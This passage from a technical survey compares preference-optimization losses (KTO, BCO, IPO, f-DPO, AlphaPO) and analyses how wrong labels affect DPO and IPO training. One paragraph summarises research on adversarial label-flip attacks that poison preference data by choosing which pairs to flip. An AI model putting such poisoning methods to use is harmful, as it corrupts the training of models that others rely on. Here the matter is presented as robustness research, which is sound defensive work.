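| KTO, $z_0$ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, log-sigmoid | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO in mathematics but 5.3 points lower on multilingual questions, a result that appears only in the paper's appendix. The scores also depend on KTO's settings. Raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 2 lowered the mathematics score to 43.0, and reducing it to 0.5 lowered the reasoning score to 30.5.

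All methods used DPO's default learning rate unless stated otherwise. This probably gave KTO no advantage, since its best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. It may well have hurt ORPO, which was designed to train a pretrained model in one stage at a higher learning rate.

To test whether KTO benefited from seeing both responses in each pair, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt. KTO still beat DPO on most tests with half the data. In a similar test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. KTO trained on the rest won 63.1% of comparisons against the dataset's own answers, compared with 60.0% for DPO and 65.2% for KTO trained on all the data. The margins of error are near 4 points, so the reduced-data KTO and DPO results are too close to separate. Human raters saw a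 clearer difference between KTO trained on all the data, which won 72.9% of the time, and DPO, which won 62.1%, on 214 comparisons each.

In an experiment with Llama-7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after up to 90% of the desirable responses were discarded and $\lambda_D$ was raised to 13.33 to compensate. This shows that KTO doesn't need each response to be paired with another. However, the remaining labels still came from comparisons, so the experiment didn't test labels that people had given to single responses.

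Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested KTO without a reference model, using a uniform distribution in its place. The distance from the reference point then becomes the response's log-probability plus the policy's entropy, though the paper prints a minus sign instead of the plus. This version beat DPO on most tests in the table but trailed standard KTO on all but one. It needed $\lambda_D$ at 1.75, and changing that to 1.5 or 2 lowered scores by several points. They report that this version strictly outperformed ORPO, but ORPO was better on multilingual questions.

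### What splitting a pair discards

Splitting a preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable response turns a relative judgement into an absolute one. Suppose the two answers to a hard prompt deserve 2 and 4 out of 10, and the two answers to an easy prompt deserve 7 and 9. Splitting both pairs labels the 4 desirable and the 7 undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conversion naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

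DPO avoids this problem because it compares only responses to the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in its derivation. With a single response the term does not cancel, and $z_0$ can't remove it because $z_0$ is one number for a whole batch of prompts. Gorbatovski and colleagues link the gap between pairwise and pointwise objectives to prompt-specific biases of this kind. They did not test KTO itself, but one of their pointwise objectives, APO-Zero, is identical to KTO on split pairs, apart from a constant, when $z_0$ is zero and both weights are 1.

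An advantage of scoring responses separately is that KTO gives some guidance about the level of the two implicit rewards as well as their difference. If both log-probabilities in the example pair fell by 10, DPO's loss would not change. With $z_0$ still at 1, KTO's loss would rise from 0.45 to 0.69 for the chosen response and fall from 0.38 to 0.18 for the rejected one, a small net increase. For a correctly ordered pair, the total is lowest when $z_0$ is halfway between the two implicit rewards.

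Scoring responses separately may help less when the two responses are nearly identical. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) trained models on tool calls in which the right and wrong versions could differ by a single value. DPO's gradient almost vanished because the contributions from the two responses mostly cancelled. KTO can have the same problem when both responses are in one batch. If $\lambda_D = \lambda_U$ and the responses have equal implicit rewards, KTO gives them equal and opposite weights, so the gradients from their shared text cancel.

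*Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) measures each response against a batch-level reference point, as KTO does, but combines the chosen and rejected responses in a single pairwise loss. The method can weight the two responses differently, but unlike KTO, it requires paired data.

### When single labels are the only data

Users of a deployed chatbot usually see one answer and may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Without a second judged answer to the same prompt, DPO has no pair to train on. Automatic checks can also label individual responses. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies KTO to programs labelled by running them. If every program sampled for a problem fails, they can't form a pass–fail pair, but KTO can still train on them.

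With real single labels, unlike split pairs, the good and bad responses may answer different kinds of prompt. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes well but codes badly. Its thumbs-up data would be mostly writing and its thumbs-down data mostly code, so the label would partly reflect the subject of the prompt.

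Their method, BCO, trains the policy as a classifier with a log-sigmoid loss on each response. They prove that this loss is an upper bound on DPO's, although for the example pair the bound is 1.07 and the DPO loss is 0.40. BCO also shifts the reference point to the midpoint between the two groups' average rewards, and reweights the thumbs-down examples. A prompt nine times as likely to come from the thumbs-down data as from the thumbs-up data gets a weight of one-ninth. Unlike KTO, BCO keeps updating the policy on responses that it scores badly. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) considers this an advantage because those examples still provide a useful gradient. It also makes BCO more vulnerable to wrong labels.

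Jung and colleagues simulated user feedback by treating UltraFeedback responses with a helpfulness score of 5 as thumbs-up and all others as thumbs-down. KTO did not improve a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model on two of the three resulting datasets, while BCO improved it on all three. On paired data from HH-RLHF, KTO improved on SFT by only about half as much as DPO did. However, all the methods used the same learning rate, 0.000001, and KTO usually needs a higher rate than DPO, which may explain part of its weaker results.

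## Families of loss functions over the preference margin

A pairwise objective gives each response a score and applies a function to the difference between the two scores. SimPO and the preference terms of CPO and ORPO change DPO's score but keep its logistic function, $-\log \sigma$. Other objectives, such as IPO and SLiC, change the function. Researchers have generalised both kinds of change into families that include DPO or SimPO as a special case. KTO is outside these families because its loss does not depend only on the difference between two scores.

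### One form for DPO, IPO and SLiC

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat a preference pair as a classification problem: given two responses, predict which one the labeller chose. Any standard classification loss $f$ then gives a preference objective, known as GPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta m)\big]$$

Here $m$ is DPO's preference margin, which starts at zero for every pair. The function $f$ must slope downwards at zero so that training begins by raising the margin. For the example pair, $m$ is 7 and the scaled margin $z = \beta m$ is 0.7.

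| Objective | $f(z)$ | Loss for the example pair | Effect of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic, $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ | 0.40 | Raises the margin |
| IPO | Squared, $(z - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ | 0.04 | Lowers the margin |
| SLiC | Hinge, $\max(0, 1 - z)$ | 0.30 | Raises the margin |

IPO's loss is zero when $z$ is 0.5, which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 means a margin of 5. The example pair's margin is 2 above this target, so IPO lowers it. The hinge loss raises the margin until it reaches 10 and then stops. SLiC, which uses the hinge loss, is older than DPO. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used SLiC to train summarisation models and found it competitive with PPO and easier to tune. Its loss also has a supervised term, which GPO leaves out.

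Papers give different targets for IPO. Tang and colleagues and Raheja and Pochhi write the loss as $(z-1)^2$, which puts the target at 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The paper that introduced IPO puts it at 5, as does the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The two versions are equivalent if one $\beta$ is twice the other, but at the same $\beta$ they move the example pair's margin in opposite directions.

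The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the scaled margin up, which is the slope of $f$ with its sign reversed. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin down.

| Margin | Scaled margin | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −3.0 | 0.95 | 7.0 | 1 |
| −7 | −0.7 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.33 | −0.4 | 1 |
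| 30 | 3.0 | 0.05 | −5.0 | 0 |

When the margin is very negative, the magnitude of the logistic loss's gradient with respect to the margin levels off at 1, while that of the squared loss keeps growing, so a few badly misranked pairs can dominate an IPO update. Some of those pairs may be mislabelled. At large positive margins, the logistic gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, the hinge gradient is exactly zero, and the squared loss strongly pushes the margin back down towards its target. Tang and colleagues also list a truncated squared loss, which equals the squared loss below its target and zero above it. ξ-DPO's loss has roughly this shape but is applied to a different score.

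Close to a margin of zero, the logistic loss is almost a squared loss too:

$$\log(1 + e^{-z}) \approx \log 2 - \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{8}$$

This approximation is lowest at $z = 2$, which is a margin of 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with a target of 20 instead of 5, and it would need a $\beta$ of 0.4 to match IPO at 0.1. A comparison at the same $\beta$ is between a weakly regularised DPO model and a strongly regularised IPO model.

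### Why IPO gives the margin a target

IPO comes from a different family, ΨPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define by the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy's response $y$ competes against a response $y'$ drawn from $\mu$, the distribution that produced the dataset's responses. $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. It acts on the probability of being preferred, whereas GPO's $f$ acts on the margin. (Raheja and Pochhi call the GPO form ΨPO, which invites confusion.)

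Suppose $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log \frac{q}{1-q}$. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is the difference between their rewards. Averaging over $y'$ leaves the reward of $y$ minus a constant, so the objective is the same as RLHF's, and DPO has the same optimum.

Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the preference probability from 99% to 99.33% adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 60%, and at 100% the log-odds are infinite. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can therefore fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. Dividing that difference by $\beta$ leaves it infinite, so DPO's optimum gives the losing response a probability of zero however large $\beta$ is.

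People rarely all prefer the same response, but preference datasets often hold only one label per pair. If 80% of people would prefer the first response, that label records a 100% preference for one response or the other. The table gives the margin that minimises each loss for a single pair when $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy can produce any margin.

| Labels favouring the first response | DPO | IPO | Hinge |
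|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 | 10 or more |

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is named for its choice of $\Psi$, the identity function $\Psi(q) = q$. A response's reward is then its average win rate against $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1. Two rewards can therefore differ by at most 1, so no margin at the optimum can exceed $1/\beta$. This bound does not require the Bradley–Terry model.

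To avoid estimating win rates, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues turn the objective into a regression on labels. Each pair enters twice: in its recorded order the target for the margin is $1/\beta$, and in the reverse order the target is 0. Adding the two squared errors gives, up to a constant and a factor of 2,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

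The proof requires the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently from $\mu$. Many datasets don't meet this condition, for example because they pair the best of five responses with the worst. On such data, IPO still keeps the margin near its target, but it no longer exactly maximises the average win rate.

When there are two responses, the preference is unanimous and the reference model gives each response a probability of 50%, IPO's optimal policy writes the preferred response 99.3% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1, 62% if it is 1 and 51% if it is 10. DPO's optimal policy writes it 100% of the time in all three cases. Because IPO's optimum has an exact formula in terms of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study how the choice of responses to label affects the final policy.

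The evidence in the original paper comes from toy problems without a language model. In one, the dataset contained three preferences, A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 steps DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every $\beta$ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as $\beta$ increased.

Another toy problem had four responses, with circular preferences among the first three. The fourth response beat each of the others 75% of the time. IPO preferred the fourth response, while DPO was reported to prefer the first, which beat the second 99% of the time but usually lost to the third and fourth. If every comparison is equally common, DPO's optimum would also put the fourth response first, because a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by average win rate, as IPO does. The reported difference may have come from how the experiment sampled comparisons or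 from incomplete training.

### Replies to the overfitting argument

The argument applies to DPO's optimum, and developers usually stop training long before reaching it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the problem. DPO's gradient also shrinks as the margin grows, which slows further gains. If a single pair's margin rose at a rate proportional to its gradient weight, at a $\beta$ of 0.1 it would take about 640 times as long to reach 70 as to reach 7.

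In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of updates, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They chose this stage because developers often stop fine-tuning early to avoid overfitting. The drawback of stopping early is that the number of steps then does part of what $\beta$ was meant to do, and developers have to choose that number by experiment.

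Limited model capacity may also keep margins from growing without bound. All margins can go to infinity together only if the model can order every training pair as labelled. A model that treats two similar pairs alike can't do this when their labels conflict, because the conflicting labels then act like a single uncertain preference. Tang and colleagues likewise expect losses that keep pushing margins up to be "reasonably well behaved" in practice, because preferences over responses are almost never deterministic. This protection weakens as models grow relative to their datasets, because a large model can memorise individual labels.

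Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why two-stage training may overfit less than DPO. A reward model cannot output infinite rewards, and developers often regularise it further. It therefore underfits unanimous labels, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this restraint because it has no separate reward model, though its policy may also underfit.

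IPO also shares some of DPO's problems. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but does not keep either one close to its value under the reference model. As with DPO, both probabilities can fall together without changing the loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can also reach zero loss with a pair still in the wrong order. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 10 units and the target is 5, a perfect fit leaves the rejected response about 150 times as probable as the chosen one. DPO would keep increasing the margin on that pair, though by ever smaller amounts.

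### Changing the score with f-divergences

DPO's score, the log-ratio, comes from the reverse KL divergence in RLHF's penalty. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it does little to keep the policy producing everything the reference model could, and the policy's answers tend to become less varied. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses and penalises the policy for dropping any of them.

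Both belong to the f-divergences, a class defined by a convex function of the probability ratio $u = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This function is written $g$ here to distinguish it from GPO's $f$. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, repeat DPO's derivation with a general f-divergence as the penalty and find that the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g'(u) + \text{constant}$$

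The constant cancels within a pair, as in DPO. This requires $g'$ to be invertible and undefined at $u = 0$, which ensures that the optimal policy gives every response nonzero probability. The condition rules out using the chi-squared divergence alone, although Liu and colleagues describe work that uses it as a stronger restraint against over-optimisation.

Wang and colleagues call the resulting family f-DPO. In the example, training has multiplied the chosen response's probability by about 20 and the rejected response's by about 0.018. The scores below leave out $\beta$ and any constants that cancel.

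| Penalty | Score | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log u$ | 3.00 | −4.00 | 7.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log \frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 0.64 | −3.33 | 4.0 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | $(1 - u^{-\alpha})/\alpha$ | 1.55 | −12.78 | 14.3 |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | −0.05 | −54.60 | 54.5 |

With forward KL, nearly all of the margin comes from the fall in the rejected response's probability. The chosen response's score is already close to its maximum of zero, so making it more probable would barely reduce the loss. These scores also depend on the level of the two probabilities. If both log-probabilities fell by 10, DPO's margin would stay at 7, but the Jensen–Shannon margin would rise from 4 to 7. The joint decline would therefore reduce the Jensen–Shannon loss but leave DPO's loss unchanged.

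Wang and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF with each penalty. Reverse KL had the highest accuracy, their measure of alignment, at 67.2%, followed by Jensen–Shannon at 66.8%, the α-divergence with α at 0.5 at 61.7%, and forward KL at 54.3%. The order was reversed for diversity, with the share of distinct two-word sequences in the output at 0.151 for reverse KL, 0.159 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.210 for forward KL. They conclude that developers can trade accuracy for variety by choosing the divergence. The scores are on very different scales, though, so if $\beta$ was the same for every penalty, the strength of regularisation may explain some of the difference.

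The similarly named *f-PO* family (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes the function instead of the score. It uses an f-divergence to measure how far the policy is from the optimal policy, whereas f-DPO uses one to measure how far the policy is from the reference model. When the data consist only of labelled pairs, the f-PO loss compares a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(\beta m)$ to one that lands heads with probability $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for doubt about the label. This loss depends on the margin alone, and DPO and another objective, EXO, are special cases. For any positive $\epsilon$ the best margin is finite. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$ it is 46, the same as DPO's optimum when one response is preferred 99% of the time.

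### AlphaPO: a family that contains SimPO

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, apply the α-divergence score to SimPO's length-normalised likelihood, $P(y)$, the typical token probability that also appears in ORPO:

$$r_\alpha(y) = \beta\, \frac{1 - P(y)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The rest of the loss is the same as SimPO's, including the target margin $\gamma$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the score approaches $\beta \log P(y)$ and the method reduces to SimPO. When $\alpha$ is −1, the margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two likelihoods. SimPER combines the $\alpha = -1$ score with a linear loss instead of a logistic one.

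For the example pair, which SimPO ranks wrongly, the margin before multiplying by $\beta$ is −0.16 when $\alpha$ is −1, −0.85 when it is 0 and −4.68 when it is 1. A positive $\alpha$ enlarges differences between unlikely responses, so it puts more weight on misranked pairs. In a one-token example from Gupta and colleagues, the two responses have log-probabilities of −1 and −2. With SimPO's score, the gradient is 1.26 if the pair is ranked correctly and 3.41 if not. With $\alpha$ at 1, these become 0.44 and 46.77.

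Gupta and colleagues wanted to control how far the chosen response's probability falls during training. In their experiments, values of $\alpha$ far from zero in either direction kept both the margin and the chosen response's likelihood closer to where they started. A slightly positive $\alpha$ gave the best chat scores. On an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B model, with pairs labelled by PairRM, AlphaPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.4%, against 42.1% for SimPO. The relative gain over SimPO was 7% to 10% across the Llama and Mistral models. On Gemma 2, AlphaPO had a slightly higher length-controlled win rate, but SimPO and DPO did slightly better on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that does not correct for length.

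Wang and colleagues used the same kind of score with a reference model and no length normalisation, and found no value of $\alpha$ that beat ordinary DPO. Any benefit from $\alpha$ therefore seems to depend on the rest of the objective.

### What a family can and cannot show

Writing objectives as members of a family makes their differences easy to see. DPO and IPO use the same data, reference model and score, so a researcher can swap one loss function for the other without changing anything else. A continuous parameter such as $\alpha$ also defines intermediate objectives that researchers would be unlikely to propose separately.

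Tang and colleagues prove that, for any $f$ in the GPO family, the policy that minimises the loss is also the optimal RLHF policy for a reward function fitted with the same $f$. DPO's link to RLHF is therefore no reason to prefer the logistic function over others in the family. Changing $f$ also doesn't fix DPO's weakness that the loss covers only responses in the dataset.

Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six different losses, using a wide range of $\beta$ for each. They tested each model every 2,000 steps for 20,000 steps, treating the judgements of an 11-billion-parameter preference model as ground truth. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were similar in height and came at a similar KL divergence. The squared losses did best with $\beta$ near 1 and most of the others with $\beta$ near 10, which fits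 the prediction that squared losses regularise more strongly. In a second test, which used the language model PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of $f$.

Zhao and colleagues, in *RainbowPO*, tuned DPO and IPO separately and found that DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, even though IPO makes weaker assumptions about preferences. These results suggest that the squared loss has no general advantage over a well-tuned logistic loss, at least for summaries and chat.

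A family that contains DPO has an advantage in such comparisons, because if the search includes DPO's own setting, the best member cannot score below DPO on the data used to choose it. AlphaPO, which contains SimPO, has the same advantage over it. Even if $\alpha$ had no real effect, random variation between training runs would probably put some value other than SimPO's ahead, so a higher best score is not enough to show that the new score function is better.

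## What wrong labels do to preference training

The choice of loss function matters most when the policy ranks a pair opposite to its label, and some of those labels are wrong. Labelling errors with a common cause add up across a dataset instead of cancelling out, as random errors can.

### Kinds of label noise

Random flips swap the chosen and rejected responses in each pair with the same probability $\epsilon$, whatever the responses contain. Researchers often add such flips on purpose. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swapped each pair independently at rates from 0 to 30% and gave every method the same corrupted data.

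Labels are wrong more often when the two responses are close in quality. Im and Li model this by drawing the label $y_w \succ y_l$ with probability $\sigma\big((r_w - r_l)/\omega\big)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the true rewards and a larger $\omega$ makes labels more random. With $\omega$ at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward gap of 3 then reverses the label 5% of the time and a gap of 0.2 reverses it 45% of the time, so most errors fall on pairs where the choice hardly matters.

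One-sided bias arises when annotators reward something other than quality. If being longer adds 1 to an answer's reward, people pick it over an equally good shorter answer 73% of the time. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but the model then fits the bias more closely. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that confident wording skewed how many factual errors annotators noticed.

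An attacker who flips labels deliberately can choose the pairs that matter most. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) allows the attacker at most $K$ flips and studies a log-linear policy, whose log-probability differences are linear in its parameters. Let $v$ be the difference between the two responses' features and $z$ the scaled margin. The correct label contributes a gradient of $-\beta\sigma(-z)v$ and the flipped label $+\beta\sigma(z)v$. Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, a flip changes the gradient by $\beta v$ whatever the value of $z$, so the attacker can rank pairs by the size of $v$ before training. The attacker can also choose flips that all shift the gradient in the same direction, whereas random flips shift it in scattered directions and partly cancel.

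### Measured noise rates

Estimates of how many labels are wrong in a single dataset vary widely with the method. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had three members of their lab relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, asked the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare a pair with a similar one that seemed to contradict it and judge which label was wrong.

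Other audits use a trained model to find suspect labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the original labels and counted the pairs where it scored the rejected response higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a classifier assigns low probability. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives two figures for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's scores.

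| Dataset | Check on the labels | Share in doubt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Three people, 160 pairs | 25% reversed, another 25% "both are bad" | Yeh and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,490 random pairs | 14.9% | Song, Watson and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Reward model trained on the same labels | 25% | *RLTHF* |
| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab | 39.0% | Pan and colleagues |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | Reward model trained on the same labels | 20% | *RLTHF* |
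| SHP (Reddit answers) | Cleanlab | 47.8% | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | Cleanlab | 6.1% | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | Independent reward model | About 25% | *When Data is the Algorithm* |
| UltraFeedback | Agreement with people | 32–41% | *When Data is the Algorithm* |
| HelpSteer | Cleanlab | 3.6% | Pan and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Cleanlab | 1.4% | Pan and colleagues |

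The Cleanlab figures are probably not flip rates for pairs. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have judged each response separately. A response is hard to classify as chosen or rejected without the other response in its pair. A rate near 50%, as for SHP, may mean only that the classifier could barely predict the labels.

The other methods have problems too. Human relabelling covered only 160 pairs, so its 25% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. When Song, Watson and colleagues gave test pairs to language models from three companies, any two models agreed on only 60–68% of them, mainly because some had a lower threshold for marking a label wrong. A reward model trained on the disputed labels may have learned some of their errors. Even so, flipping the labels it marked as wrong improved DPO's win rate over SFT on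 both HH-RLHF and TL;DR.

Im and Li cite an estimate that 25–30% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. It comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which trained ten reward models on the data and treated a pair as probably mislabelled if the models on average favoured the rejected response. If 25% is right, the "clean" baseline in a label-flipping experiment already has a 25% error rate, and flipping a random 20% of the labels raises it to 35%.

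### Why one label cannot separate a mistake from a disagreement

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer response A, and annotators record the opposite of their preference with probability $\epsilon$. The label favours A with probability

$$q = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p)$$

$q$ is 0.8 if everyone prefers A and 20% of labels are mistakes, or if 80% of people prefer A and nobody makes a mistake. A label for B is an error to correct in the first case and a real minority view in the second, but no loss function can distinguish the two from that label alone.

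*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which is disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which is disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. Collecting several labels per pair shows which pairs divide people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts a pair as divided if annotators chose different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are divided. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on another language task in which disagreement persisted as more ratings were collected, so it was not all error.

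Collecting several labels for the same pair doesn't show why people disagree, so Yeh and colleagues had their annotators write down their reasons. In pairs with low agreement, 28% of the disagreement came from subjective questions, 29% from different criteria and 37% from different thresholds, such as how much harm is too much. Where annotators agreed that both responses were bad, the original labellers had been forced to pick one, often more or less arbitrarily.

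Preference labels also depend on how they are collected. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that rating two responses separately and ranking them side by side gave inconsistent preferences in up to 60% of cases.

### Where the margin settles under random flips

Suppose many pairs are so alike that the policy gives them all the same margin $m$, and a share $\epsilon$ of their labels is flipped. A flipped pair has the loss of a correct pair with margin $-m$, so DPO's average loss is

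$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The slope is zero where $(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \epsilon\,\sigma(\beta m)$. Since $\sigma(\beta m)/\sigma(-\beta m) = e^{\beta m}$, the margin settles at

$$m^*_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

For IPO, whose coefficient is written $\tau$ here, the average of the two squared errors is $(1-\epsilon)\big(m - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2 + \epsilon\big(m + \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$, which is lowest at

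$$m^*_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{1-2\epsilon}{2\tau}$$

| Flipped labels | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite | 5.0 |
| 5% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 2.0 |

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives both results by tracking how the margin changes during training. Without flipped labels, DPO's margin grows like the logarithm of training time, while IPO's approaches its target exponentially. With flipped labels, DPO's margin settles at a finite value, while IPO's approaches a lower target at the same rate as before. The paper's equations also imply that, with 5% of labels flipped and both coefficients at 0.1, DPO's margin approaches its final value about 40 times more slowly than IPO's in the last part of training. A DPO run may therefore end long before its margin settles.

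The derivation assumes that the policy can't distinguish flipped pairs from correct ones. But a model that memorises individual labels can increase each pair's DPO margin without bound in favour of the response labelled as preferred, even when the label is wrong.

In one realistic run, the model learned the opposite of most of the wrong labels. Song, Watson and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on HH-RLHF with DPO for one epoch. At step 100, pairs with confirmed wrong labels had almost the same loss as clean ones. By step 1,200 the loss was 0.955 on the wrongly labelled pairs and 0.543 on the clean ones, and the model ranked only 41% of the wrongly labelled pairs the way their labels did. But the researchers had searched for labels that clashed with those of similar pairs, which are the easiest errors to correct by training on the rest of the data. A bias shared by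 a whole group of similar pairs would be much harder to find this way. Flipping or deleting the errors they found, about 2% of the training data, raised accuracy on the original test labels from 68.5% to 69.0%.

### How well the predicted margins match real training

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane tested the noise prediction by training Qwen3-8B on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 mathematics problems, with different shares of the labels flipped.

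| Flipped labels | Measured DPO margin | Formula with $\beta = 0.1$ | Formula with fitted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,041 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 5% | 114 | 29 | 130 |
| 10% | 97 | 22 | 97 |
| 20% | 64 | 14 | 61 |

The measured margins are about four times the formula's values. The two match when $\beta$ is replaced with $\beta/4.4$, a value fitted to the run without flipped labels. Xu and colleagues define this fitted constant by how fast the margin grows, but the margin's settling point depends on the $\beta$ inside the logistic function. The derivation gives no reason for these two quantities to be equal, so the agreement is more a useful regularity than a confirmed prediction. The fitted factor also falls from 4.4 to 1.9 on the full dataset.

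The qualitative result is stronger. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO's final margin fell from 465 to 44 on the full MATH dataset, from 257 to 41 on school mathematics and from 160 to 46 on programming problems. IPO's margins stayed between 0.3 and 8.5 on all three, though they were often not near the predicted 5 without flips or 4 with them. Across seven models trained without flips, DPO's margins ended between 204 and 1,540 and IPO's between 0.5 and 7.2. However, DPO's margins vary widely with the random seed. Four runs that differed only in seed reached 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps, and the lowest is not far above the 114 measured with 5% flips.

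The largest margins also don't fit the simple theory. At a margin of 1,540 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO's gradient weight is about $10^{-68}$, so a pair's own gradient can't have pushed its margin that far. The likely causes are updates for other pairs, which change the same parameters, and the Adam optimiser, which enlarges small gradients.

Xu and colleagues also tested two predictions that don't involve flips. When they removed the rejected response's term from DPO, accuracy on held-out mathematics pairs was 66.5%, compared with 99.5% when the term had a quarter of its usual weight. Replacing DPO's reference model with a newer copy of the policy every 200 steps raised DPO's best accuracy from 50% to 73%, close to SimPO's 75%.

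### Label-smoothed SimPO and its distant settling point

If random flips keep the margin finite, a developer can get the same effect by pretending that some labels are flipped. This is called label smoothing. Xu and colleagues add it to SimPO and call the result TPO-S:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO-S}} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\delta) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\delta), \qquad \delta = \beta\,(s_w - s_l - \mu)$$

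Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are average log-probabilities per token and $\mu$ is a target margin. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, $\mu$ to 0.5 and $\epsilon$ to 0.05, and predict that the margin will settle at about 29. Including $\mu$ makes it 30. A second variant, TPO-H, gets a finite target from a Huber loss, which is squared near the target and linear further away.

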